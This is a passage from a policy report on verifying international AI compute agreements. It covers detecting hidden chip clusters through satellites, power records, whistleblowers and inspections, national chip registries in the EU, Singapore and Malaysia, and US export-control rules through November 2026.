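Aircraft can photograph a site from the side and resolve details of a few centimeters. In Memphis, photographs from a chartered plane showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus when xAI's permits covered 15, and the company began to remove the extra ones after the public complained. But aerial photographs, like satellite images, show only the outside of a building, and a container with ordinary air conditioners doesn't stand out from any angle. A government that wants to hide chips can also close its airspace.

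Electricity records can also help locate undeclared chips, because an AI cluster draws about the same amount of power around the clock, whereas most commercial buildings use far more by day than by night. A monitor with access to a utility's records could list every customer with a large, flat load, but the list would also include aluminum smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, big hospitals and cryptocurrency mines. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. That is an average of about 75 megawatts per site, several times the size of the AI site a monitor might be looking for.

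The list grows quickly as the power limit falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, roughly the power used by 100 H100-equivalents. Millions of ordinary businesses in the United States alone use as much power as a cluster that size.

Owners can also avoid the utility by generating their own electricity. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, while 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, so a military could probably power a large cluster without the public grid. More companies now plan to build their own power plants for commercial reasons. As this becomes common, a data center without a grid connection will look less suspicious.

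Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining satellite images with electricity records, because a building that looks normal may still use an unusual amount of power. Suppose satellites miss 30% of sites of a certain size and electricity records miss 40%. If the two kinds of error are independent, both methods miss only 12% of the sites. Independence is a realistic assumption when nobody is hiding anything. Someone hiding a site will try to disguise both its appearance and its power use, so the two methods together would miss more than 12%.

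Two further methods are useful mainly once a site is under suspicion. Agencies can monitor the site's internet traffic, but the bulk of a training run's traffic stays on the cluster's internal network, and a developer can do without most of the rest. Agencies can also place sensors near a building to detect vibration and noise from its cooling machinery. This is most useful for underground sites, which cameras can't see, although Scher and Thiergart note that such methods may not by themselves distinguish a data center from another kind of underground facility.

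### People who know about the site

A large data center takes many people to build and run, and some of them may reveal that it exists. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing a wide range of people, from AI researchers to hardware vendors and air-conditioning technicians, because discrepancies between their accounts may point to an undeclared site. Scher and Thiergart rate human sources, including spies and accidental leaks, as highly feasible and think governments could have them in place within a year.

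A secret site is more likely to be reported if more people know about it. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows has a 0.5% chance of reporting the site in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it that year is 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92%, if 500 people know, and about 22% if 50 people know. This is why Koopmanschap and Barten expect human sources, too, to become less useful as sites shrink.

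The 0.5% figure is the weak point in this calculation, since a state can select loyal staff, tell them as little as possible and threaten their families. Baker and colleagues like whistleblower programs because they are simple and have precedents, but say it is unclear how well the programs would work, since that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they stay. Interviews have a similar weakness, because people may be able to lie without the interviewer noticing. Better lie detectors might help, though Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse them.

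Scher and colleagues are more optimistic. They reason that states will only sign an agreement as strict as theirs if concern about AI is already widespread, which would make whistleblowers likely. This doesn't quite follow for a secret project's own staff, because managers would recruit the people least worried about AI. It is more convincing for outsiders such as electricians and truck drivers, whom managers can't choose as carefully.

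A state can gather its own intelligence without anyone's permission, but that intelligence is hard to use in public. If a government says a secret source told it about a hidden cluster, other countries can't easily check the claim, and the government may not want to reveal the source. An arrangement in which several countries must agree before acting therefore needs a way to turn a private suspicion into evidence that everyone can see.

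### Challenge inspections

A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of a site that another party suspects, whether or not anyone has declared it. Inspectors can enter the building and see whether it contains AI chips, which none of the other methods can determine.

Inspectors need to choose which sites to visit first because there are too many to visit quickly. Baker and colleagues would use satellite images and public information to choose them. By an estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a team that visited 100 sites a year would need between 3 and 13 years to cover the data centers above 10 megawatts, and at least a century to cover those above 0.1 megawatts. Neither figure includes buildings that their operators don't call data centers, so both probably leave out secret ones.

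Delays also matter, because an owner may be able to remove chips from a small site while access is being argued about. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, however, would still have its cooling plant and heavy power connection when inspectors arrived. An agreement could set a short deadline for entry and allow satellite monitoring of the building in the meantime. It could also treat refusal as a violation in itself, because otherwise a state with a secret cluster would refuse.

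Some undeclared chips may be hidden in declared data centers that inspectors already visit, where a large power supply and a lot of cooling would not look suspicious. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that inspectors compare these data centers with their design documents to check for hidden rooms.

### Sites that someone is hiding

All the size limits so far assume that the owner does not try to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten find that if the owner does try, nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think hiding 100,000 would be difficult, but they say that this part of their analysis is very uncertain and that the answer depends on what intelligence agencies can do when they combine all their methods.

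People sometimes suggest the seabed as a hiding place. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a model there with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Microsoft kept 864 servers in a steel capsule off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and a Chinese company, Highlander, now runs commercial underwater data centers off Hainan. The cluster in the study would be much larger, needing 150 to 200 megawatts and about 75 to 100 capsules of 2 megawatts each. Nobody has independently verified an underwater capsule of that capacity.

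Power and cooling are manageable, since undersea cables already carry far more than 200 megawatts and cold water is plentiful. The main obstacle is maintenance. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one about every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Technicians often fix such faults by unplugging a connector or cleaning a cable, which nobody can do inside a sealed undersea capsule. Microsoft's undersea servers failed an eighth as often as those on land, but the dry nitrogen that protected them would not prevent faults in optical connections. A state could install a lot of spare equipment and accept long delays, but this would make sense only if secrecy were the main aim.

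The study also considers how monitors might detect the cluster once it is running. The temperature rise in the water is the heat released per second divided by the heat needed to warm the water that flows past by one degree:

temperature rise = *P* / (*C* × *v* × *w* × *d*),

where *P* is the heat output, *C* is the heat capacity of a cubic meter of water, *v* is the speed of the current, *w* is the width of the cluster and *d* is the depth over which the water mixes. In a calm lake, 150 megawatts would warm the water by about 0.7°C, or by 2.4°C in summer, when only the top 10 meters mix. A satellite might notice that. In most coastal waters the current carries the heat away, and the change disappears in natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C.

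Sound is slightly more promising. Electrical transformers hum at a steady pitch, and an underwater microphone could pick up the cluster's from roughly 5 to 20 kilometers away. But a country's territorial sea extends 22 kilometers from its coast, so the microphone would generally have to be inside those waters. Ships and wind farms hum at the same pitch, so monitors would still need to send a sonar vehicle to see what was there. Teague and colleagues suggest that parties to a treaty could agree to allow such equipment in likely areas.

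Construction is much easier to notice. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables that such a cluster needs. Monitors can track these ships by satellite and by their radio transponders, and can watch the few shipyards able to build the capsules. They would miss construction that the state finished before monitoring began, though according to the study, repair ships would probably keep returning to the site.

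Teague and colleagues conclude that a hidden cluster is unlikely to be built on the seabed. Underground sites would be easier to maintain, and a cluster disguised as an ordinary industrial building would be easier still, because deliveries and staff attract no attention. Such sites may be easier to detect than an underwater cluster once they are running, but they are far easier to build unnoticed. A monitoring body with a limited budget would therefore do better to search warehouses and mines than the ocean.

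This study and the Federation of American Scientists study both find that the best time to look is during construction. For anything built before the agreement, monitors would have to rely on archived satellite images, which for many places are easier to get than recent ones.

### Training spread over many small sites

So far the search has been for one large site, but a developer could also split the work among many small ones. Developers normally keep their chips together because the chips must constantly exchange updates to the model over very fast cables. In distributed training, groups of chips at different sites each work on part of the data and exchange their updates over the internet. This is less efficient, but it undermines any rule based on location, because monitors could know where every chip is and still miss that the few at each address are all training the same model.

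The strictest drafts have this problem too. MIRI's draft sets a limit of 16 H100-equivalents and counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or are working together on a job. It therefore already banned distributed training, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) admits that the ban was hard to enforce. A violator could keep each site below 16 and, if inspectors found one, deny that it was part of a larger cluster.

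MIRI's researcher built a simulator to estimate how well such networks could train large models, and then proposed a second limit. A site would also count as a covered cluster if its chips had more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory in total, which is what 16 H100s have. Memory matters because each site has to hold a large amount of data about the model. Take a chip with a third of the H100's speed and the same memory. The old rule would have allowed 48 of them at an unregistered site, and the new one allows 16. According to the simulator, the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and forces the violator to use five times as many sites. (The simulator extrapolates from published experiments to sizes that nobody has tried, so these figures are rough.)

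MIRI considers it highly unlikely that a network of undeclared chips spread across tens of thousands of sites could stay secret. If governments bring most existing chips into monitored facilities at the start, a violator would have trouble collecting enough of them. Technicians would have to visit every site, and some might report the network. A challenge inspection of one site might also reveal traces of its connections to the others, even if the operator had tried to disguise the traffic.

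That is plausible for a frontier-scale model, but the same draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, which takes far fewer chips. A hundred sites with 16 H100s each could do that in about two weeks at half their rated speed. Slow connections would lengthen this, perhaps by a lot, but a violator with several months to spare would still need hundreds of sites at most, and correspondingly few technicians. MIRI's second and third methods are much weaker at that scale, so the defense depends mainly on the first, which is to leave few chips outside monitored facilities.

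### What happens as training needs less computing power

Today's detection methods suit proposals with high limits on cluster size. Two of the drafts that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban clusters above 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. Satellites can often detect clusters of those sizes if nobody hides the site. The two drafts also set licensing limits of about 100 and 1,000 H100s, which are too low for satellites to be useful.

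The proposals would also have to become stricter over time. Scher and Thiergart cite a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms. At that rate, any limit would have to fall to about a ninth of its original level within two years to keep covering equally capable models.

According to Scher and Thiergart, the computing power that chips deliver per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. A projection for one site is consistent with that rate. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (updated in September 2026) estimates that this Nebraska data center has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts, and projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts two years later. That is an increase from 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt now to about 2,300 in 2028. A 10-megawatt building would look the same from above in both years but hold almost three times as much computing power in 2028.

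The table combines the two trends for a forbidden project that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today, assuming that each thousand initially draws one megawatt and that the training run stays the same length.

| Years from now | H100-equivalents needed | Power with today's chips | Power with the newest chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| 1 | 33,000 | 33 MW | 21 MW |
| 2 | 11,000 | 11 MW | 4 MW |
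| 3 | 3,700 | 4 MW | 0.9 MW |

If a secret project can get the newest chips, its power use drops below 10 megawatts after about a year and a half. If governments track all new chips from the factory, the project can use only the chips it hid at the beginning, and the drop takes a little more than two years. Tracking new chips therefore delays the drop by only about seven months, though it also stops the hidden stock from growing.

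Neither rate is fixed. An agreement might slow algorithmic progress by restricting research, but Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how much time this would gain. A secret project would also have to learn of each improvement and get it to work without the help of a large research community. On the other hand, the table starts with a large project, and a project that needs only 10,000 H100-equivalents today is already at the 10-megawatt limit.

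## Each country monitoring its own chips

National-only monitoring, in which no outsider has a right to check, needs a law requiring owners or operators to report their chips, an authority that can audit the reports, and penalties for hiding chips or lying about them. Most existing rules supply only part of this, because governments wrote them to save electricity, keep cloud services running or regulate AI models.

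### What existing rules record

The table converts power limits into H100s at 1.3 kilowatts per chip.

| Rule | Status | Smallest site or model covered | Is the site's location reported? | Is the number of AI chips reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | Clusters of about 100,000 H100s | Yes | No, only total computing power |
| EU AI Act | In force | Models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP | No | No |
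| EU energy reporting | In force | 0.5 MW, about 400 H100s | Yes | No |
| Singapore's Digital Infrastructure Bill | Passed in October 2026 | 3 MW, about 2,300 H100s | Yes, through the license | No such duty announced |
| Malaysia's disclosure plan | Bill expected in 2027 | No minimum announced | Yes | Yes, for imports of chips under US export controls |

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) came close to creating a national inventory of the largest clusters. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed one had to report its existence, location and total computing power, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute*. Because the threshold of 10^20 operations per second applied to each cluster separately, a company with three clusters of 50,000 H100s each would not have had to report any of them. A report of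 total computing power also doesn't identify individual chips, so an auditor could not have checked it against the serial numbers in a building.

The order lasted about fifteen months. Ansari thinks it showed that governments can run such a reporting system, but points out that nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if a company had a reason to lie.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy and water use every year. An official with both sets of reports would know who had trained large models and which buildings used a lot of power, but not which buildings held AI chips. Inspectors could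 still use the energy reports as a starting list of buildings, though the directive exempts data centers that serve only defense or civil protection.

Britain relies on cooperation, and its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. China makes companies register certain algorithms and public AI services with its internet regulator, but this requirement covers software rather than chips.

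Singapore has passed a law that contains much of the machinery needed to monitor chips, although it was written for other purposes. Operators there will need a license for any data center whose computing equipment draws 3 megawatts or more, and a second license with security duties from 10 megawatts. License holders will have to report disruptions and meet energy-efficiency standards. Lee's *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (2026) reports that the regulator can fine companies up to S$1 million or 10% of their turnover in Singapore. The government's summary, MDDI's *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026), mentions no duty to count chips. According to the summary, the law also exempts data centers that a company uses only internally from the 10-megawatt license, so a developer that trains models in its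 own building might need only the 3-megawatt one.

The 3-megawatt limit is low enough that Singapore's list of licensed sites probably includes AI clusters no foreign government could identify by satellite, since satellite images become unreliable somewhere below 10 megawatts. Adding a question about chips to the license form would be a small change, and the law already allows further requirements for IT equipment, though its drafters had efficiency in mind.

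India is at an earlier stage. A proposed framework for its states would connect data centers above 20 megawatts to the control centers that balance the grid, according to The Indian Express' *Why NITI Aayog wants stricter power, water checks before approving data centres*. *India's Data Centre Boom* (Gupta, 2026) describes how states could also require certified meters and independent checks of the water's source in areas short of water. A chip inventory would similarly need measurements that the operator can't easily alter and checks by someone else.

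### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia would go further than any of these by counting imported chips. Since July 2025, it has required a permit for anyone sending high-performance US AI chips out of the country or through it, according to MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025). But a permit system mainly records the people who apply. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in November 2026 that some parties had rented space in Malaysian data centers, imported chips and then re-exported them.

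Malaysia's planned law would cover electricity use as well as chip imports, and the government would know who is behind each data center and where it is. The country has approved 117 data center projects, of which 55 are running.

Johari soon narrowed the plan. Operators will have to declare only GPUs subject to US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). That is enough to reassure Washington about smuggling, but an agreement on AI development would probably need to count other chips too. Johari's ministry had no details yet about data centers' customers in China. An analyst told the newspaper that operators had never had to disclose such information and that most had signed confidentiality agreements. Some rent out only space, power and cooling, and may not know who ultimately uses the machines.

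A count of imports isn't the same as a count of chips in the country. The present stock is

chips at the start + imports + domestic production − exports − scrapped chips.

Malaysia's plan would provide a count of chip imports, and its permits provide a count of legal exports. A chip recorded on arrival and later smuggled out would stay in the records, so the official total would be too high. Someone would have to compare that total with the chips physically present to notice the error.

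Malaysia's government hopes that electricity data will help it monitor AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* explains why the data can't give a count. Nvidia's H100 is rated at 700 watts and its B200 at 1,000, but either can draw less. If the chips in a building are drawing 10 megawatts, they could be 10,000 B200s running at full power or about 20,000 H100s running at 70%. In practice, an official has only the building's total power use, which also includes processors, memory, networking and cooling.

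Malaysia's Energy Commission has already compared data centers' declared power demand with their metered use, for a different reason. In June 2025 the country's data centers were using 603 megawatts, or 47% of the maximum demand they had declared, according to w.media's *Data centers in Malaysia consume 50% of declared demand; risks stranded assets* (2025). The commission concluded that some companies had probably reserved power speculatively. That is reasonable, but a data center whose chips had gone abroad would also use far less power than it had declared. An official would have to go inside to check whether the chips were there, and Johari did not say whether officials would inspect sites or whether operators would have to report chip models and serial numbers.

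A national authority is also limited to enforcing its own country's laws, and something that another state considers a violation may be legal there. One example is Speedmatrix, the Malaysian unit of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company accused of channeling Nvidia chips to Chinese users, which it denies. Johari first said that he had no plans to investigate. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that he could not see which law applied if the company bought the GPUs for its own data centers. Within a week Malaysia was investigating, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*.

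### What a declaration is worth to other states

Reports under these laws go to the home government, which decides whether to share them with other states. Johari said the Malaysian government can tell US authorities which data centers are using the chips if they want confirmation, according to Malaysiakini's *政府将立法监管数据中心，研究取缔管制晶片再出口* (2026). This would help the US follow up on a particular shipment, but unless Malaysian officials had visited the site, the US would learn only what the operator had told them.

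If a state does publish a declaration, others can test it only with their own intelligence. Suppose a rival initially puts the chance that the state is hiding a cluster at *p*, and its satellites and agents would find such a cluster with probability *d*. If they find nothing, the rival's new estimate should be

*p* × (1 − *d*) / (1 − *p* × *d*).

If *p* is 30% and intelligence would find a very large site nine times out of ten, the estimate falls to about 4%. It falls only to about 28% for a small site that intelligence would find one time in ten. The declaration doesn't appear in the formula because a cheating state would publish the same reassuring list as an honest one. In this simple model, nearly all of the rival's confidence about small sites has to come from something other than the declaration or intelligence.

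Declarations have some value that the formula leaves out. If a state has never said how many data centers it has, a satellite image of an unfamiliar one proves very little. If the state has published a list of all its large AI sites and this one isn't on it, the state has to explain what the building is for. A false declaration is also risky for the state, because any of the officials who prepared it could later reveal that it was false.

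How much others can check depends on what the state publishes. If it lists its sites, they can use satellite images to confirm that a building stands at each address and has roughly the right amount of cooling. They can't check a national total this way if the state publishes nothing else. Even a state that lists its sites could overstate how many chips each one holds. For example, a state with 300,000 H100s could claim that all of them were at one site, keep only 200,000 there and hide the rest. The declared total would match the manufacturer's sales records, and satellite images might not expose the difference, because estimates of a site's power based on them can be uncertain by more than a factor of two.

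### Reasons to begin at home

The best argument for national monitoring is that a government can start without anyone else's agreement. International bodies take much longer to set up. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, note that the United States first proposed international control of nuclear material in 1946. Serious discussions began seven years later, and it took another four years to negotiate the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency and bring it into force.

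The tools for domestic monitoring are also more developed than those for a treaty. Cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses, for how many hours and with how much power, for billing. Ansari considers these records usable for domestic regulation now, whereas the most demanding hardware for a treaty, such as tamper-resistant meters built into chips, would take six to eight years or more to develop and spread. A domestic law still takes time to pass, and Singapore's officials are working out the details of theirs.

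A government also has powers at home that foreign inspectors are unlikely to get. It can compare customs records with tax filings, order a utility to hand over its meter data and send police into a warehouse. National monitoring can therefore make it hard for a company to hide chips from its own government.

No foreign inspector enters a building at this level, so no secrets are revealed to rivals. Companies must still disclose some to their own government, and Bernabei and colleagues expect resistance to a national database of chip use and location. They cite Apple's refusal in 2016 to help the FBI unlock a suspected terrorist's iPhone. A list of sites and serial numbers is less intrusive than unlocking a phone, but companies will want to know who can read the list and how well the government protects it.

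The resulting inventory would also be useful for any later agreement. Without an inventory, negotiators would first have to find out how many chips each side has, when both sides would have a reason to understate the number. Ansari wants countries to coordinate their standards for chip registries now, which seems sensible because registries that identify chips differently would be hard to combine later.

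### When the state is the violator, or the chips leave

National monitoring does not protect other countries if the government itself is cheating, because the authority responsible for finding hidden chip clusters works for the government that built them. Even honest inspectors may have orders to stay away from military sites.

A government can also be lax without planning to cheat. According to The Straits Times, data centers made up 35.2% of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, so a strict audit could threaten a large part of the country's economic plans. When Singapore's parliament debated its law, some members asked whether the new requirements would drive investment to neighboring countries. Regulators know that their country may lose business if it counts chips more carefully than others do.

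National authorities also can't follow chips across borders, though a registry may show that a chip has stopped reporting or that its owner has shipped it abroad. If the country where it arrives keeps no registry, the chip disappears from every official record. Companies can also exploit differences between countries without moving any chips. Suppose ten countries each require reports on clusters of 10,000 H100s or more. A company could keep 9,000 in each, and no government would receive a report on any of the 90,000. Ansari compares splitting a training run in this way to dividing a bank transfer to stay under the limits in money-laundering rules, and notes that it is hard to detect unless the cloud providers share information. Detection is also hard unless governments share information.

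A state can end its own monitoring at any time. The US reporting duty ended when a new president took office, and no other country had a legal right to object.

### Making self-monitoring more credible

A state that wants others to believe its figures can do several things without giving them a right to inspect.

A country can publish totals for the chips it monitors. Outsiders could compare figures by chip model and year of purchase with manufacturers' sales, and figures by region with power use. Neither would reveal which company has which cluster. Publishing the addresses of the largest sites would help more, and would give up little secrecy where satellites can already see them.

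A state can also commit itself to a list of its chips without revealing it, by publishing only a hash of its chip registry, a short string of characters computed from the file. Nobody can reconstruct the registry from the hash, but changing even one serial number would produce a different hash. If the state later admitted inspectors, they could recompute the hash from the list it gave them and see whether anyone had changed the list. The hash wouldn't show that the original list was true, but it would stop a state from secretly changing an old declaration just before its first inspection.

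The home authority can build a record that outsiders can judge by publishing how many sites it visited, how it chose them, how many discrepancies it found and whom it punished. An authority that has fined a well-connected company is more believable than one that reports perfect compliance every year. The size of the fine also matters. S$1 million is roughly the price of a few dozen H100s, so a fine of 10% of turnover would do much more to deter a company with a large hidden cluster.

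Governments could also review each other's systems. Ansari describes a suggestion to copy the Financial Action Task Force, whose members adopt common rules against money laundering and assess how well each applies them. Reviewers would examine laws, staff and procedures without needing to count chips. A review can expose a weak regulator, but a competent one that is helping to hide a cluster could pass.

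The most convincing step a government can take is to invite outside auditors. The value of their visit depends mostly on who chooses what they inspect. If the government picks the buildings, the visit shows only that some of its chips are where it says they are. If the auditors draw a random sample from the full registry and reach those chips before anyone has time to move them, the visit tests the accuracy of the whole registry, though not whether it is complete. Unlike a right of entry, an invitation can be withdrawn, and a government that had begun to cheat would have a strong reason to withdraw it, although other states would notice that the visits had stopped.

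## A supplier state monitoring chips abroad

Supplier-led monitoring, in which the seller checks its buyers but they don't check the seller, relies on the threat of cutting off supply. A government that invites outside auditors can withdraw the invitation at any time, but it will hesitate if it would lose its supply of AI chips. The United States runs the main supplier-led system.

TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, so US authority over them depends on the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to chips made abroad with American technology. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the law still applies once the chip is part of a foreign-made server. A Taiwanese company that sells such a server to a Malaysian one may therefore need the US government's permission.

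### How a license leads to an inspection

If a sale needs a license, the exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. BIS can refuse or approve the sale with conditions. It might require that the chips stay at a named site, that the operator refuse certain customers, and that someone report regularly on both. The buyer accepts the conditions to get the chips, and BIS can add new conditions to the next license.

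BIS can send an export-control officer to the site for an end-use check, to find out whether a buyer is keeping to the conditions. The officer can compare the machines with the license and ask who uses them, but can't enter a building in another country without permission, and the host government may not cooperate. In October 2022, BIS announced that it can put a company on its Entity List if a government's sustained lack of cooperation keeps BIS from checking the company's compliance, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022). Companies on that list can't buy controlled US technology without a license, and often can't get one. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) adds that BIS automatically considers a listing when a check is blocked.

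The penalty falls on the company, even if it would have willingly admitted the officer. This may seem unfair, but it gives companies a strong reason to press their own government to let the officer in.

BIS can also fine violators up to about $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, and individuals can go to prison for up to 20 years in criminal cases (Mondaq, 2026). Fines are hard to collect from a company with no assets in the United States, and people who never travel there are hard to arrest, but the United States can still penalize both by refusing to sell them more chips.

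That threat is a stronger deterrent for buyers that expect more future business. Suppose a company could gain $50 million by diverting one shipment, and expects to earn $20 million a year from US chips over the next five years. Losing its supply would cost it $100 million, so diversion pays unless BIS has a better than even chance of catching it. A shell company that a smuggler set up last month expects no future earnings, so the threat doesn't deter it. BIS therefore has to make sellers check who owns each buyer.

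The threat of losing supply also works slowly, because chips already delivered keep running. Scher and Thiergart put progress in computing power per watt at about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, three years after losing its supply, a buyer would be running chips about a quarter as efficient as new ones. That would seriously handicap a cloud company, but a government that needed its chips for a single forbidden training run would have finished long before then.

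### Changes in US policy since 2022

Buyers have had to follow a long series of changes.

| Date | What the United States did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | Extended license requirements to the Gulf states, Vietnam and other countries |
| January 2025 | Published the AI Diffusion Rule, with licenses required worldwide |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and made deals with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia |
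| December 2025 and January 2026 | Approved sales of some advanced chips to China, with case-by-case licenses |
| July 2026 | Gave the UAE more favorable treatment |
| November 2026 | Formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, restricted remote access and added five countries to the license list |

BIS extended the controls in 2023 after seeing Chinese organizations use third countries to obtain or access chips they couldn't buy directly, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). BIS has widened the controls several times since, usually for the same reason.

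The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the official text of the Diffusion Rule, was the most ambitious attempt to bring the whole AI chip trade under one system. It sorted the world into three tiers. The first contained 18 close partners, which faced few restrictions. Most countries were in the second, with a limit on how much computing power they could import. The third contained China and other countries under US arms embargoes, which could expect to be refused chips.

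To apply those limits, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) planned in its guidance to publicly track how much of each country's allocation had been used. A shipment under an ordinary license would count against the host country's allocation, while a company with special approved status would have its own. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) notes that this status came with conditions on access and security. These records would have been a useful starting point for an international declaration, but like Malaysia's planned count of imports, they would have missed later smuggling.

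The US government dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, days before most of its requirements were due to begin, so companies never had to comply. The official reasons included the burden on industry and diplomatic tension with partners that the rule had given "second-tier" status (Swanson 2025, *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule, Issues Targeted Guidance*). BIS promised a replacement. Officials floated a graded scheme in March 2026, but no general replacement appeared until November.

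In the meantime, companies weren't sure which older controls still applied, because the Diffusion Rule had moved some of them to a different part of the regulations. BIS had to confirm that chips for companies based in China and other listed countries still needed a license (Holland & Knight, June 2026).

The administration preferred to negotiate with individual countries. Its deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia in May 2025 allowed large exports of advanced chips to selected users, who had to accept strict security and reporting requirements, according to Mondaq. The UAE has since gained a position between the old tiers. Most shipments there need a license, but BIS reviews applications with a presumption of approval. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) adds that no license is needed if the recipient and all the users are on a list of approved companies.

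Approving a company once is much less work than examining each of its shipments, but a mistake about one company then affects everything it buys. Approved companies in the UAE therefore still have to follow the restrictions on certain users and uses, including the new ones on data centers.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS released an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. One part concerns who uses the chips and another where they go.

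The restriction on users applies to data centers everywhere. A supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips are going to a data center that gives companies from certain countries access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). These countries are Macau and the members of Country Group D:5, which according to The Vanguard USA (2026) include China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so the rule also covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore.

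TPP is the measure of chip speed in US export law. It is the chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length.

An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840. With 8-bit numbers it works about twice as fast, and the result is nearly the same. The number of H100s that reaches the limit is therefore

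12,000,000 / 15,840 ≈ 758,

which agrees with the usual figure of about 750. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed, so the limit is also about 750 H200s. Nvidia's newer B200 performs roughly 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 36,000, and some 330 of them are enough.

A limit of 758 H100s is low for an export rule. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice that amount as a small order without a license. The limit would still be too high for the strictest draft treaties. At full speed, 758 H100s could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks. They would draw only about one megawatt, too little for satellites to identify the building, so BIS has to rely on records of customers.

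The rule also applies after delivery. Suppose a data center rents 700 H100s, with a total TPP of about 11.1 million, to a Chinese company. If it rents the company another 100, the total rises to 12.7 million and the operator needs permission, because BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer. Location checks would miss this change because the chips have not moved.

A supplier has to find out how the data center screens its customers and whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that if the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew a license was necessary. An officer on an end-use check has to find evidence that something is wrong, but under the new rule a data center may lose its supplier if it can't show that its customers are acceptable.

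The questions also cover the customers' customers. A supplier may also need a license if a company from an unrestricted country rents the chips to train models for a Chinese company. This is a sensible precaution, but a data center would have trouble finding out whom its customers are training models for.

Splitting the chips between buildings doesn't necessarily keep a company under the limit. The rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as a unified whole. If a Chinese company connected 700 H100s at each of ten sites for one training run, the sites would count as linked and the total would be far over the limit. If it used them for ten unrelated jobs, each site would apparently stay below the limit, and the company would have 7,000 H100s. An operator who sees only one of the ten contracts can't easily tell whether the sites are linked.

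Data centers that already served such companies on a large scale have 90 days from November 19, or until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one risk losing access to US chips. The Legal 500 notes that the rule doesn't specify what happens to an operator that applies but doesn't get a license in time.

The restriction on users has one exception. Data centers can provide any amount of computing power for commercial recommender systems, which rank products or videos, if someone files a report with BIS. This will help online shops and social media companies, but it also creates an obvious way to cheat, because an inspector who counted the machines couldn't tell whether they had been used to rank videos or to train a language model.

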